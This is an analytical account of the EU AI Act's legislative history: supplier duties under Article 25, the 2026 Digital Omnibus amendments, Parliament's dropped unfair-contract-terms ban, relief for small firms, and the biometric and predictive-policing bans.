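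Under Article 28 of the Commission's 2021 proposal, a company became the provider of a high-risk system if it sold the system under its own name, changed its intended purpose or substantially modified it. After a change of purpose or a substantial modification, the original provider was no longer considered the provider and had no duty to help the new one. Article 25 of the final law covers the same subject, and most of what it requires of suppliers came from Parliament.

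### Parliament's Article 28

The European Parliament rewrote the article in June 2023, in Amendments 390 to 397. Any distributor, importer, deployer or other company became the provider of a high-risk system if it did one of the following:

- put its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modified a high-risk system that remained high-risk afterwards
- substantially modified an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that it became high-risk

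The Commission's list covered only systems that were already high-risk. Parliament's version also covered a firm that turns a general writing assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants.

The original provider still stopped being the provider, but it now had to give the new provider the technical documentation and any information, technical access or other assistance that the new provider needed to comply and could reasonably expect. Parliament drafted the clause carelessly, and its phrase "information capabilities of the AI system" probably lacks a word.

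Parliament applied the same duty to the maker of a foundation model if someone "directly integrated" the model into a high-risk system. This mattered because the law distinguishes a model, which is the trained component, from a system, which is the product around it, with an interface and usually a purpose. A duty on the provider of a system doesn't bind a company that only sells access to a model, even though that company may know most about why the product fails.

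For other suppliers, Parliament relied on contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party supplying tools, services, components or processes for it had to sign a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and assistance the provider needed from the supplier to comply fully with the Act. The Commission had to write voluntary model contract terms and publish them free of charge on the AI Office's website. In a separate Article 28a, Parliament also wanted to ban unfair contract terms that a larger company imposes on a small one.

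To protect suppliers, Parliament required them to disclose trade secrets only if the parties had first taken the measures needed to keep them confidential under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive. A supplier could therefore insist on a confidentiality agreement but could not opt out of helping.

### What Article 25 kept in 2024

The Council's general approach of December 2022 also covered the subject. It treated a company as the provider if the company changed the purpose of an ordinary system and so made it high-risk. It also required providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with firms that wanted to use them for high-risk purposes, and to give those firms the necessary information. Only Parliament asked for help from the provider of any other AI system, for written agreements with suppliers and for model contract terms.

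| Subject | Parliament's Article 28, 2023 | Article 25, 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting one's name on a high-risk system | Makes a company the provider | Same, but a contract may allocate the duties differently | In both mandates, with the Council's exception |
| Turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one | Makes a company the provider after a substantial modification | Makes a company the provider after a change of purpose | In both mandates, in the Council's wording |
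| Help from the original provider | Documentation, information, access, assistance | Information, access and assistance, unless it has ruled out high-risk use | Diluted |
| Help from model makers | Same duty as the original provider | General documentation under Article 53 and a supply agreement | Diluted |
| Written agreement with suppliers | Required | Required | Kept |
| Model contract terms | The Commission must write them | The AI Office may write them | Dropped as a duty |
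| Trade secrets | Protective measures before disclosure | General respect for trade secrets and intellectual property | Diluted |

The Council's test for when an ordinary system becomes high-risk is easier to apply to a firm that changes the system's purpose but not its software. The practical difference from Parliament's test is small, because Parliament's definition of a substantial modification also mentioned changes of purpose.

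Parliament's biggest loss was a new exemption in Article 25(2). The original provider has no duties to its successor if it has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The idea probably came from the Council, whose general approach had a narrower exemption for general-purpose systems. The final law extended the exemption to all AI systems and dropped the Council's conditions that the provider act in good faith and have no sufficient reason to expect misuse. For general-purpose systems, the final law is therefore more lenient towards suppliers than either mandate was.

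A supplier can use the exemption by adding one sentence to its terms of use. Some suppliers may still not want it, because they would lose customers in fields such as hiring, credit and education. It is most attractive to companies that earn most of their revenue from ordinary office use and consumers. Those companies also sell the general tools that a small firm is most likely to adapt.

The requirement for a written agreement, now in Article 25(4), has no such exemption. It does exempt suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but Parliament's mandate had contained a similar exemption, so this was not a concession to the Council. Although the 2024 wording did not name AI models among the things a third party might supply, it excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exemption, which only makes sense if the legislators counted models as tools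 or components. A model maker could have argued that the requirement didn't cover models, but its case would have been weak.

Article 25's paragraph on trade secrets seems to contain a numbering mistake. It protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3, but paragraph 3 covers manufacturers that build AI into products such as lifts or toys, and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. The negotiators probably meant paragraph 4, on supply agreements. The 2026 amendment did not correct this.

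### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is an EU law that amends several others at once. EU leaders had called for action a year earlier, after former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi published reports on the single market and Europe's competitiveness, respectively.

The Commission mainly wanted to delay the duties for high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that had to enforce the duties. The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament preferred fixed dates, and the final law made the Commission's latest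 dates the fixed start dates.

The governments' ambassadors agreed on the Council's mandate on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The first trilogue took place the same day, and staff worked through most of the text in the next three weeks. The best source for that stage is the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a leaked note to the ambassadors dated 17 April that contains the four-column document.

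The note lists five topics for the politicians to settle at a second trilogue on 28 April, and Article 25 wasn't among them. The hardest was probably Parliament's demand to take products such as toys, lifts and medical devices out of most of the AI Act and rely on their own safety laws instead. The presidency reported that no government supported this. As one fallback, it suggested taking out only the products covered by some of those laws, such as the one on machinery, and the final law did this for machinery alone. Parliament wanted existing systems to mark AI-generated content by 2 November 2026 and the Council by 2 February 2027. They agreed on 2 December 2026.

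Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release. Support was much weaker than in March. The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

### How the Omnibus changed Article 25

Only Parliament wanted to change Article 25. The Commission had proposed no changes, and the Council's cells in the leaked table are empty. On 12 March, Parliament's officials provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to makers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that day in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. The plenary adopted both changes two weeks later in Amendments 37 and 72 (European Parliament, *Simplification of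 the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Amendment 37 rewrote Article 25(2), on help from the original provider. The wording changed twice more before it became law:

| | Act of 2024 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Staff draft, 17 April 2026 | Law of 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must help | Original provider of the system | Original provider, and makers of models built into high-risk systems | Original provider | Original provider |
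| Documentation | "Necessary information" | Enough to assess compliance with the provider's duties | Same, where relevant | Same, where relevant |
| Known limitations and failure modes | Not mentioned | Those that could affect high-risk uses | All known ones, where relevant | All known ones, where relevant |
| Technical access | As reasonably expected | Reasonable access for testing and validation | Targeted access | Targeted access, including for testing and validation |
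| Exemption for suppliers that rule out high-risk use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The list of items helps firms that adapt someone else's system. Under the 2024 wording, a supplier could claim that a short product description was all the "necessary information". Now it has to disclose the known ways the system fails, if they matter for compliance, and the firm no longer has to guess what to ask for. But "targeted" access probably means a test account or a fixed version of the system, and it seems unlikely to include a right to inspect the training data.

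Parliament did not try to remove the exemption, although its 2023 mandate had not included one. The 2024 text mentioned only the duty "to hand over the documentation", which left a little room to argue that a supplier still had to cooperate in other ways. The final wording makes the exemption clearer by explicitly covering the duty to cooperate as well.

Staff removed the model makers from Article 25(2) within three weeks of the vote, although they had marked the row yellow, meaning its final wording was still open. The leaked note gives no reason for the removal. The Council had no position of its own on the article to bargain with, and it could have pointed out that Article 53 already obliges model makers to document their models for downstream providers. Parliament's negotiators may also have cared more about the five topics that went to the politicians.

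Marcel Mir Teijeiro and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab, whose report the Future of Life Institute summarised, had supported the extension to model makers, provided it left out companies that clearly state that their models are not for high-risk use. Parliament's text did not clearly do this. Its exemption was for an original provider that rules out turning its "AI system" into a high-risk one, and a model maker is not the original provider of a system. On a strict reading, model makers would have had no exemption, which gave them a strong reason to oppose the amendment. The public record does not show whether they did.

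In the regulation of 8 July, the European Parliament and Council of the EU brought model makers back in a different paragraph, Article 25(4), by adding "AI model" to the list of supplies that require a written agreement. Neither Parliament's March text nor the April draft had changed that paragraph, so negotiators must have added the words after 17 April. They may have done so to compensate Parliament for its loss in Article 25(2), though this is a guess based on the timing.

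The swap weakened Parliament's demand. Parliament's version of Article 25(2) would have required the model maker to deliver specific items to the firm that builds on its model. Article 25(4) requires it to sign an agreement specifying what is necessary, and the parties work out the content. The addition settles whether a model counts as a component, but most lawyers would probably have said it did.

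Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained more time. She objects that the Act regulates too much. Amnesty International made nearly the opposite complaint, describing the Commission's proposals as an unprecedented rollback of digital protections. Neither description fits the change to Article 25, which gave suppliers more duties even though the Omnibus was meant to simplify the rules.

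### Fines for uncooperative suppliers

In 2024, Article 99(4) listed the breaches for which a company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covered the duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers, among others, but not those in Article 25. Member states had to set the penalties for other infringements themselves, so a supplier that refused to cooperate risked only the penalties in national law, which could differ from country to country.

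Parliament got most of what it asked for in Amendment 72, a new point on fines for breaches of Article 25(2), (3) and (4). The point in the final law, Article 99(4)(da), leaves out Article 25(3), on product manufacturers. This makes little difference because that paragraph makes the manufacturer a provider, and providers could already be fined for breaching their duties.

The second difference may matter more. Parliament wanted to fine "providers and third parties, including providers of general purpose AI models", while the final text refers to "providers and operators". The fine should still apply to makers of general-purpose models, because the Act counts them as providers. The Act defines "operators" as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A company that only labels training data or sells testing software is none of these,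 so an authority would probably struggle to fine it for refusing to sign the supply agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

The new fine also applies to the small provider that Article 25(4) is supposed to help, because the article obliges both the provider of the high-risk system and its supplier to reach an agreement. If there is no agreement, an authority can pursue either of them, and the small provider is usually the easier target because it sells the high-risk product.

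### A CV-screening tool under the three texts

Suppose a ten-person firm with a turnover of €1 million builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. It pays a large company with a turnover of €100 billion for access to a language model, writes the instructions and the scoring interface, and sells the tool to employers under its own name. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the firm is the provider of a high-risk system under all three texts. It does the conformity assessment itself, since the Act requires an outside body only for some biometric systems and certain regulated products.

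The firm needs the model maker to tell it where the training data came from, which biases the maker found in it, and how the model fails, for example whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding instructions in their CVs. It also needs to test a version of the model that stays the same, because an update could suddenly change the rankings.

| | Parliament's mandate, 2023 | Act of 2024 | Act as amended in 2026 |
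|---|---|---|---|
| What it can demand from the model maker | Technical documentation, information, access and assistance, plus a written agreement | General documentation of the model, plus a written agreement | Same, and the agreement expressly covers models |
| What it could demand if it adapted the company's finished chatbot instead | Same as above, from the chatbot's provider | Information, access and assistance, unless the provider has ruled out high-risk use | Documentation, known failures and targeted access, unless the provider has ruled out high-risk use |
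| Highest fine for the large company | €2 billion | €3 billion over the documentation, no EU-wide fine under Article 25 | €3 billion for either |

Parliament's mandate would have served the firm best. The model maker would have owed the firm help directly, and could not have avoided this duty by banning the model's use in hiring in its terms of use. The €2 billion fine is 2% of turnover, the limit Parliament set for foundation model providers. That limit presumably covered a refusal to help, although Parliament didn't mention that case separately.

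Under the 2024 Act, Article 25(2) does not help the firm, because the large company never sold it a system. The firm has to rely on the general documentation and the written agreement. The documentation describes the type and origin of the training data and the model's limitations, but the bias checks are in the separate file that model makers keep for the authorities. To see them, the firm has to secure access in the contract.

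The 2026 amendment strengthens the firm's bargaining position, because a model maker that refuses to sign an adequate agreement now risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, which here is €3 billion. The firm risks a fine too, but the Act applies the lower of its two limits to small companies, so the firm would pay at most 3% of its €1 million turnover, or €30,000.

The firm may have to complain to two authorities about the same supplier. Complaints about the model's documentation go to the AI Office, but Article 25 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, which national authorities usually enforce. If the firm had adapted the large company's own chatbot, the AI Office would probably handle the Article 25 complaint too, since the Omnibus put it in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model. A national authority can then ask the Office to step in, and the Office has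 four months to say whether it will.

The firm can't use Article 25 yet, because the article applies to hiring tools only from 2 December 2027. If it starts selling its tool before then and doesn't significantly change the design, the high-risk duties won't apply to it even after that date. The exception is a tool built for public authorities, for which the deadline is August 2030. Firms that launch before December 2027 therefore have little reason to ask their suppliers for anything.

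Even after December 2027, the law can't make the large company do business with the firm. If the company's terms of use forbid hiring tools, it can cut off the firm's access, and an authority seems very unlikely to fine it for failing to support a use it had prohibited. A willing supplier can offer a standard contract with a few pages of documentation and treat that as the written agreement. The firm could argue that this isn't enough for it to comply, but it can hardly negotiate with a company 100,000 times its size. Parliament had wanted to address that imbalance by banning unfair contract terms.

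## Protection for small firms: the ban on unfair contract terms and the relief that replaced it

Article 25 requires a small provider and its supplier to sign an agreement, but the small firm has to negotiate it alone. In June 2023 Parliament proposed Article 28a, which would have stopped suppliers from enforcing unfair terms against small customers. The final Act does not include it. Small firms instead got relief such as free places in test environments, shorter paperwork and lower fines. The Commission and the Council had proposed much of this relief before Parliament voted.

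The EU counts a company as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

### The ban Parliament proposed

Article 28a was Amendment 398 in the European Parliament's mandate. It covered contracts for tools, services, components or processes used in a high-risk AI system, including terms on what happened if one side broke or ended the contract. Only an SME or a start-up could rely on the ban, whatever the size of its supplier. Because the ban was limited to high-risk systems, it would have protected a small firm that built a hiring tool on a language model, but not one that built a marketing tool on the same model under the same terms.

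A term was unfair, and therefore not binding, if it met any one of three tests:

- It objectively impaired the small firm's ability to protect its legitimate commercial interest in the information concerned.
- Its use grossly deviated from good commercial practice, contrary to good faith and fair dealing.
- It created a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations.

The third test was probably the easiest to meet, since large software companies usually write standard terms in their own favour. Parliament exempted terms that simply reflected EU law.

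Parliament also listed three kinds of term that were always unfair. A supplier could not exclude or limit its liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. It could not exclude the customer's remedies, or its own liability, if it broke the contract. It also could not reserve the sole right to interpret the contract or to decide whether its technical documentation was good enough. This last rule would have mattered most for compliance with the Act, because a supplier with that right can provide inadequate documentation and declare it sufficient.

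A term would also have been unfair if it shifted the Act's penalties, or the related legal costs, from one party to the other. Without this rule, a supplier fined for withholding information from a customer could have used the contract to make that customer pay the fine. The final Act does not ban such terms, although the 2026 amendment introduced fines for suppliers that breach Article 25. Those fines will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

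The ban covered only terms that the supplier had imposed, meaning terms that the customer had tried to negotiate but could not influence. If the two sides disagreed about this, the supplier had to prove that it had not imposed the term, which helped small firms. But a firm that clicked "accept" without objecting had made no attempt to negotiate, and the supplier could have pointed this out in court. A cautious firm would have asked for changes by email and kept the supplier's refusal.

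If a court found a term unfair, the rest of the contract stayed in force wherever the term could be separated from it. The ban applied to new contracts as soon as the Act entered into force, and companies had three years to review their existing ones. The Commission had to review the list of unfair terms regularly.

Parliament did not ask any authority to check contracts under Article 28a, so a small firm would have had to invoke the ban itself in a dispute. Few firms want to sue a supplier they depend on, but a firm could have ignored an unfair term and left the supplier to sue. Large suppliers might have found it simpler to drop the worst clauses for all customers.

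### What the Data Act covers

Parliament modelled the article on a rule in the Data Act, another EU law. Negotiators reached a deal on that law two weeks after the AI Act vote. The Data Act's list of terms that are always unfair is nearly the same as Parliament's three, with "data" where Parliament wrote "technical documentation, information".

According to Mondaq's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 4*, the Data Act's rule covers terms that one company imposes on another about access to data and its use, and about liability and remedies for data-related obligations. Terms on its "black" list are always unfair, and courts presume that terms on its "grey" list are unfair unless the company that imposed them shows otherwise. The rule protects businesses of every size and has applied to new contracts since September 2025.

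| Term in a supplier's standard contract | Parliament's Article 28a | Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is not liable even for gross negligence | Not binding | Not binding for data-related obligations |
| Only the supplier may judge whether its documentation is adequate | Not binding | Not binding if the documentation counts as data |
| The customer pays the supplier's fines under the AI Act | Not binding | No specific rule |
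| The supplier may use the customer's data for its own purposes | Depends on the three tests | Presumed unfair if it seriously harms the customer's interests |
| The supplier may change the model without notice | Depends on the three tests | Probably not covered |

The Data Act therefore fills part of the gap. It helps a small firm that wants to stop its supplier from reusing the personal data or business records that pass through the model. It does much less for a firm that needs a stable version of the model to test, or an account of how the model fails. Because the Data Act defines data very broadly, a lawyer could argue that a model's documentation is data, but a clause on testing or updates mainly concerns a service.

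National law protects small firms from unfair contract terms more in some countries than in others. German courts can strike down unfair standard terms between businesses, while Danish law gives companies much more freedom to agree to unfair terms if they think the deal is worth it. Article 28a would have given small firms the same minimum protection across the EU.

### How the article disappeared

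The negotiators left Article 28a aside for the first months. The package for the July trilogue skipped rows 374 to 388 of the four-column document, which cover the value chain, unfair terms and the duties of deployers (Council of the EU, 2023). The September package also left them out (Council of the EU, note of 25 September). The negotiators may have done this because Parliament's article on the value chain also covered foundation models, which they had postponed.

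In a Council of the EU note of 24 November, the presidency reported that staff had discussed all outstanding articles in six technical meetings since the October trilogue and prepared them for the politicians to confirm or decide. Unfair contract terms were not among the twelve topics it listed for decision.

The presidency also put six questions to the ambassadors about concessions to Parliament, for example on the fundamental rights impact assessment and the bans, but none concerned contracts. The Council's general approach had no rule on unfair terms, so the presidency would normally have needed the ambassadors' permission to agree to such a rule. It most likely never intended to accept one, and staff probably dropped the article in October or November without a political debate.

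The compromise text of January 2024 no longer contained the article. The negotiators had probably dropped it before that month, because the Council of the EU describes the January work as aligning the recitals with articles that had already been agreed.

Neither the Council's notes nor press accounts of the talks explain why the article was dropped. The press focused on the disputes over foundation models and biometric surveillance.

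Parliament's ban was dropped, and the Data Act is the most plausible reason. The presidency had that law in mind that autumn, since it used the Data Act's wording in its September and November proposals on the national security exception. Governments could argue that they had just agreed a rule on unfair terms between businesses in the Data Act, and that a second one with a different test would confuse companies. Countries with a strong tradition of freedom of contract had a further reason to object. Parliament also had more important demands to defend in December. These explanations are all inferences.

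The AI Office may still write model terms for supply agreements under Article 25(4), but suppliers don't have to use them. They would have been more useful alongside Article 28a, because a court could have used them as evidence of good commercial practice.

### The relief small firms got

Most of the relief in the 2024 Act concerns a firm's dealings with authorities and certifiers. Parliament can claim only part of it:

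| Relief in the 2024 Act | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes, Art. 62(1) | Commission; Parliament limited it to firms established in the EU |
| Free access to sandboxes, Art. 58(2) | Parliament, Amendment 505 |
| Lower fees for conformity assessment, Art. 62(2) | Commission; Parliament repeated and expanded it |
| Simplified technical documentation, Art. 11(1) | Parliament and Council, in a different form |
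| Lower maximum fines, Art. 99(6) | Council |
| Simplified quality management for the smallest firms, Art. 63 | Council |

The Commission's 2021 proposal already gave small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments. The final Act gives this priority to small firms with a registered office or a branch in the EU, a slightly looser condition than Parliament's "established in the Union". The Act's provision on free access closely follows Parliament's wording, including the exception that lets authorities recover exceptional costs.

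Firms gain less from taking part in a sandbox than Parliament intended. Under Amendment 496, authorities would have presumed that a system complied with the requirements it had met in the sandbox. Under the final Act, authorities and certifiers need only take the sandbox report "positively into account", so a firm that completes the programme may have to prove compliance with the same requirements again.

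The Commission's proposal, in Article 55, already required certifiers to reduce their fees in proportion to an SME's size and market share. The lower fees are often credited to Parliament because its Amendment 456 contained nearly the same rule. Parliament's Amendment 522 added criteria such as a firm's stage of development and required the Commission to assess compliance costs regularly and work with governments to lower them. That requirement survives only in a recital, which is not legally binding. Most small firms won't benefit from lower fees anyway, because they can assess their own systems and don't have to pay a certifier.

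Both mandates would have let small firms submit equivalent documents instead of the standard documentation. The negotiators replaced this with a simplified form that the Commission must draw up and certifiers must accept. The form gives firms more certainty, because no authority can later decide that their documents were not equivalent.

The Council wanted to exempt microenterprises (fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million) from the quality management system. The final Act only lets them meet some elements in a simplified way. The Council also wanted lower percentage limits on fines for small firms. The negotiators instead capped small firms' fines at either a fixed amount or a share of turnover, whichever is lower, while larger companies face the higher of the two.

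The lower limit doesn't apply to makers of general-purpose AI models, whose fines are covered in a separate article. A start-up that trains such a model and has an annual turnover of €10 million could in theory face a €15 million fine, although the Commission has to set a proportionate amount.

Small firms also lost some relief in the trilogue. In September 2023, the presidency offered to give up the credit-scoring exemption and a similar one for micro and small firms that used their own AI to assess people for life and health insurance. Neither exemption is in the Act.

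### Cheaper compliance and fairer contracts

Relief and protection from suppliers solve different problems. The simplified form still has to cover the elements in the Act's Annex IV, which include the training data and any ready-made models or tools from other companies. Firms may be able to give less detail, but they can't describe data they have never seen if the supplier won't explain where it came from.

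The relief and the ban also burden different groups. Under the relief, the state pays for free sandbox places, certifiers earn less, and the public accepts a lighter check on some products. Under the ban in Article 28a, suppliers would have lost bargaining power and faced more legal risk. This may be one reason the relief was easier to agree on.

Relief most helps small firms that build their own technology and already have the information that the Act asks for. There is a reasonable case for preferring it to the ban, since a small firm gets the lower fine limit automatically but would have had to fight for its rights under Article 28a. The ban might also have led suppliers to raise prices for small customers or refuse high-risk uses, which Parliament's text did not prevent. These arguments are about how well the ban would have worked, and they don't show that relief can replace it for a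 firm whose main problem is a lack of information.

In 2023, small firms' associations disagreed about rules for the large model makers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted binding requirements, while Hub France IA criticized the definitions in the tiered plan.

By 2026 the public argument was mostly about the burden on small firms. The KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, called the Omnibus package "a necessary corrective". The association complained about complex conformity assessments, unclear overlaps with product-specific laws, ambiguous data rules, short transition periods and enforcement designed for multinationals. One mid-sized industrial AI company told the association that it had spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" without improving its product.

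The association is an interested party, and it published its list before the high-risk duties had started. But firms spend money preparing for a law before it applies, and a small firm has fewer people to share the work. The burdens on the list all come from the law and its enforcement, and the 2026 amendment addressed several of them.

### The 2026 extension to larger firms

In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending some of the relief to small mid-caps (SMCs), which the EU defines as companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The proposal, as circulated by the Council of the EU, followed consultations that included a panel of SMEs. Parliament supported the extension in March 2026 to help companies that lose support as they grow, according to SCL's *European Parliament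 agrees position on AI Act changes*. Because the Commission had already proposed it, the extension was not a concession that Parliament won from the governments.

The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives SMCs some of the relief but not all of it:

| Relief | SMEs | SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form | Yes | Yes, new in 2026 |
| Lower of the two limits on fines | Yes | Yes, new in 2026, except for banned practices |
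| Simplified quality management | Yes, if independent; only microenterprises before 2026 | No |
| Lower fees for conformity assessment | Yes | No |
| Priority and free access in national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in a future EU sandbox | Yes, new in 2026 | Yes, new in 2026 |

The new limit can greatly reduce the maximum fine for an SMC. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum for breaching its duties as a provider of a high-risk system falls from €15 million under the 2024 Act to €3 million, or 3% of its turnover, under the amended Act. The maximum for misleading an authority falls from €7.5 million to €1 million. The maximum for using AI in a way that the Act bans remains €35 million, whereas an SME with a turnover of €40 million risks up to €2.8 million for the same breach.

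The lower limits also protect small and mid-sized suppliers by reducing their customers' leverage over them. Once the new fines for breaching Article 25(4) apply, an SMC of the same size that refuses to sign a supply agreement will risk a fine of up to €3 million, rather than the €15 million it would have risked without the lower limit.

The Act already provided for a simplified documentation form for SMEs, and the amendment only extended it to SMCs. The law sets no deadline for the Commission to produce it. Companies need it well before December 2027, when the duties start for systems on the high-risk list.

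The biggest change for SMEs is that those without "partner" or "linked" enterprises may now meet some quality management requirements in a simplified way. Under the EU's definition, a company generally becomes a partner when it holds at least 25% of another's capital or voting rights. A start-up that sells a quarter of its shares to a large manufacturer therefore loses this relief, although the rules make exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds.

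The Commission is to specify in guidelines which elements firms can simplify. A list of planned guidelines published by IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments exchange documents, mentioned both SMEs and SMCs, but the final article covers only SMEs. SMCs get a weaker assurance in Article 17, which requires quality management to be proportionate to the provider's size. The law already applied that principle to every provider.

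The amendment also delayed some help for small firms by moving the deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox from August 2026 to August 2027. Many small firms will therefore have only a few months to use one before the duties for listed high-risk systems begin.

The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to SMEs and SMCs. It would cover only systems the Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own model and those that are part of very large online platforms. A small firm that builds a product on another company's model will usually have to apply to a national sandbox instead.

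## Biometric bans, the high-risk list and fundamental rights: what Parliament won and gave up

Governments gave up little by agreeing to relief for small firms. Parliament's demands on surveillance and fundamental rights mostly restricted the governments' own police forces and public offices, and the Council resisted them much harder. The final Act bans more practices than the Commission had proposed, but most of the added bans do not restrict the police.

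Negotiators treated these subjects as a package. In a Council of the EU note of 17 October 2023, the presidency suggested that governments accept some of Parliament's new bans in a limited form. Practices that stayed legal would go on the high-risk list, and police use of live face recognition would get extra safeguards.

### Live face recognition in public places

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, for example by comparing the faces of people walking through a station with a database. It allowed three exceptions, which the Council widened and Parliament deleted. Parliament also removed the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, so the ban would also have covered supermarkets and football clubs.

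| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not use it | Police | Police | Everyone | Police |
| Exception for finding people | Victims of any crime, missing children | Same | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
| Exception for threats | Imminent threats to life or safety, terrorist attacks | Also threats to health and critical infrastructure, imminent or not | None | Imminent threats to life or safety, terrorist attacks |
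| Exception for finding suspects | 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Also other offences with a maximum of at least five years | None | 16 types of offence with a maximum of at least four years |

Negotiators weakened Parliament's total ban, but the final exceptions are still narrower than the Commission's original ones. This is unusual for a text that passed through the Council, and Parliament's pressure is the obvious reason. The list of offences shrank from 16 in the October note to 13 in the Council's note of 24 November, then returned to 16 in the final Act when negotiators added environmental crime, armed robbery and sabotage.

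The safeguards also became weaker between October and the final text. The October note listed options to allow live face recognition only on a judge's decision and to make governments report, perhaps twice a year, how many people were on the watch lists and how often the systems made mistakes. Under the Act, either a judge or an independent administrative authority can authorise a search. National authorities report once a year, mainly on the number of authorisations and their results, so the public will not learn the error rates from these reports.

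In an emergency the police may start using the system and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. They must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use the system, even in an emergency, whereas the November draft would have let them do it afterwards.

The police can use the exceptions only in countries that pass a law allowing it. In other countries, Parliament's total ban on police use effectively applies. The ban does not apply to private companies anywhere, although data protection law lets a shop scan its customers' faces only in narrow circumstances.

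None of these limits apply to the intelligence services. The Council had excluded national security from the whole Act, and in November the presidency reported that Parliament seemed to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording. The final text changes that wording but keeps the exclusion for systems used exclusively for national security.

### The bans that Parliament added

Parliament added five other prohibitions on biometric and police systems, none of which were in the Council's general approach. The presidency told the ambassadors in November that it knew governments had "very limited flexibilities" on the subject, so it proposed accepting only part of the list.

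| Practice | Parliament's ban, June 2023 | Act of 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting face images in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | Total | Total | Kept |
| Inferring people's emotions | In police work, border control, workplaces and schools | In workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Diluted |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data | All sensitive or protected traits | Race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, with an exemption for police | Diluted |
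| Predicting crimes | Predictions about individuals or groups from profiling, character or past behaviour | Predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or character | Diluted |
| Searching recorded footage for a face | Allowed only with prior judicial authorisation, for a serious crime already committed | High-risk, with authorisation for targeted searches | Diluted |

The ban on face scraping survived intact because the governments had little reason to fight it. They had indicated in October that they were open to it. The ban mainly affects companies that sell face databases, although a police force that relied on such a company would lose its supplier.

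The October note proposed either banning specific uses of emotion recognition in workplaces, schools, policing and border control, or banning it only in workplaces and schools. Negotiators chose the second option. An employer may not use AI to check whether call-centre staff sound or look cheerful, but a border agency may use a system that claims to detect nervousness if it meets the high-risk requirements. The ban has a safety exception, which was meant for uses such as detecting that a driver is tired.

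The ban on predictive policing covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. It prohibits a system that labels someone a likely burglar from age, address and personality, but allows an officer to use a system to support an assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Parliament's version had no such limit, and it also covered groups and administrative offences. The presidency objected because governments considered these tools important for police work.

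Because of a drafting problem, Parliament's rule would have stopped police from searching recorded footage for a murderer. It defined serious crime by reference to an EU treaty article on cross-border offences, which, according to the October note, lists corruption but not murder. The final rule covers any criminal offence and lets police request authorisation up to 48 hours after they start a search. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, which is probably the most common kind of search.

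The police also kept exceptions from other parts of the Act. In urgent cases they can use a high-risk system before its conformity assessment, and they register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. According to the Council of the EU's note of 26 January 2024, the governments had to agree in return that data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, would supervise high-risk systems used by the police.

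### The high-risk list and the filter

Parliament also wanted to lengthen the list of high-risk uses, and its best result was on elections. Systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or people's voting behaviour are now high-risk, but tools that only help to organise a campaign are not. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists the election systems among Parliament's additions. Parliament failed to add the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms. It also failed to add migration forecasting systems, which the presidency thought had a negligible effect on fundamental rights. Its addition of systems that identify people at borders survived, with an exemption for checking travel documents.

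The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every listed use as high-risk, while the Council exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament had also opened a loophole, although critics later blamed the Council and industry for the one that followed. Under Amendment 234 of Parliament's mandate, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

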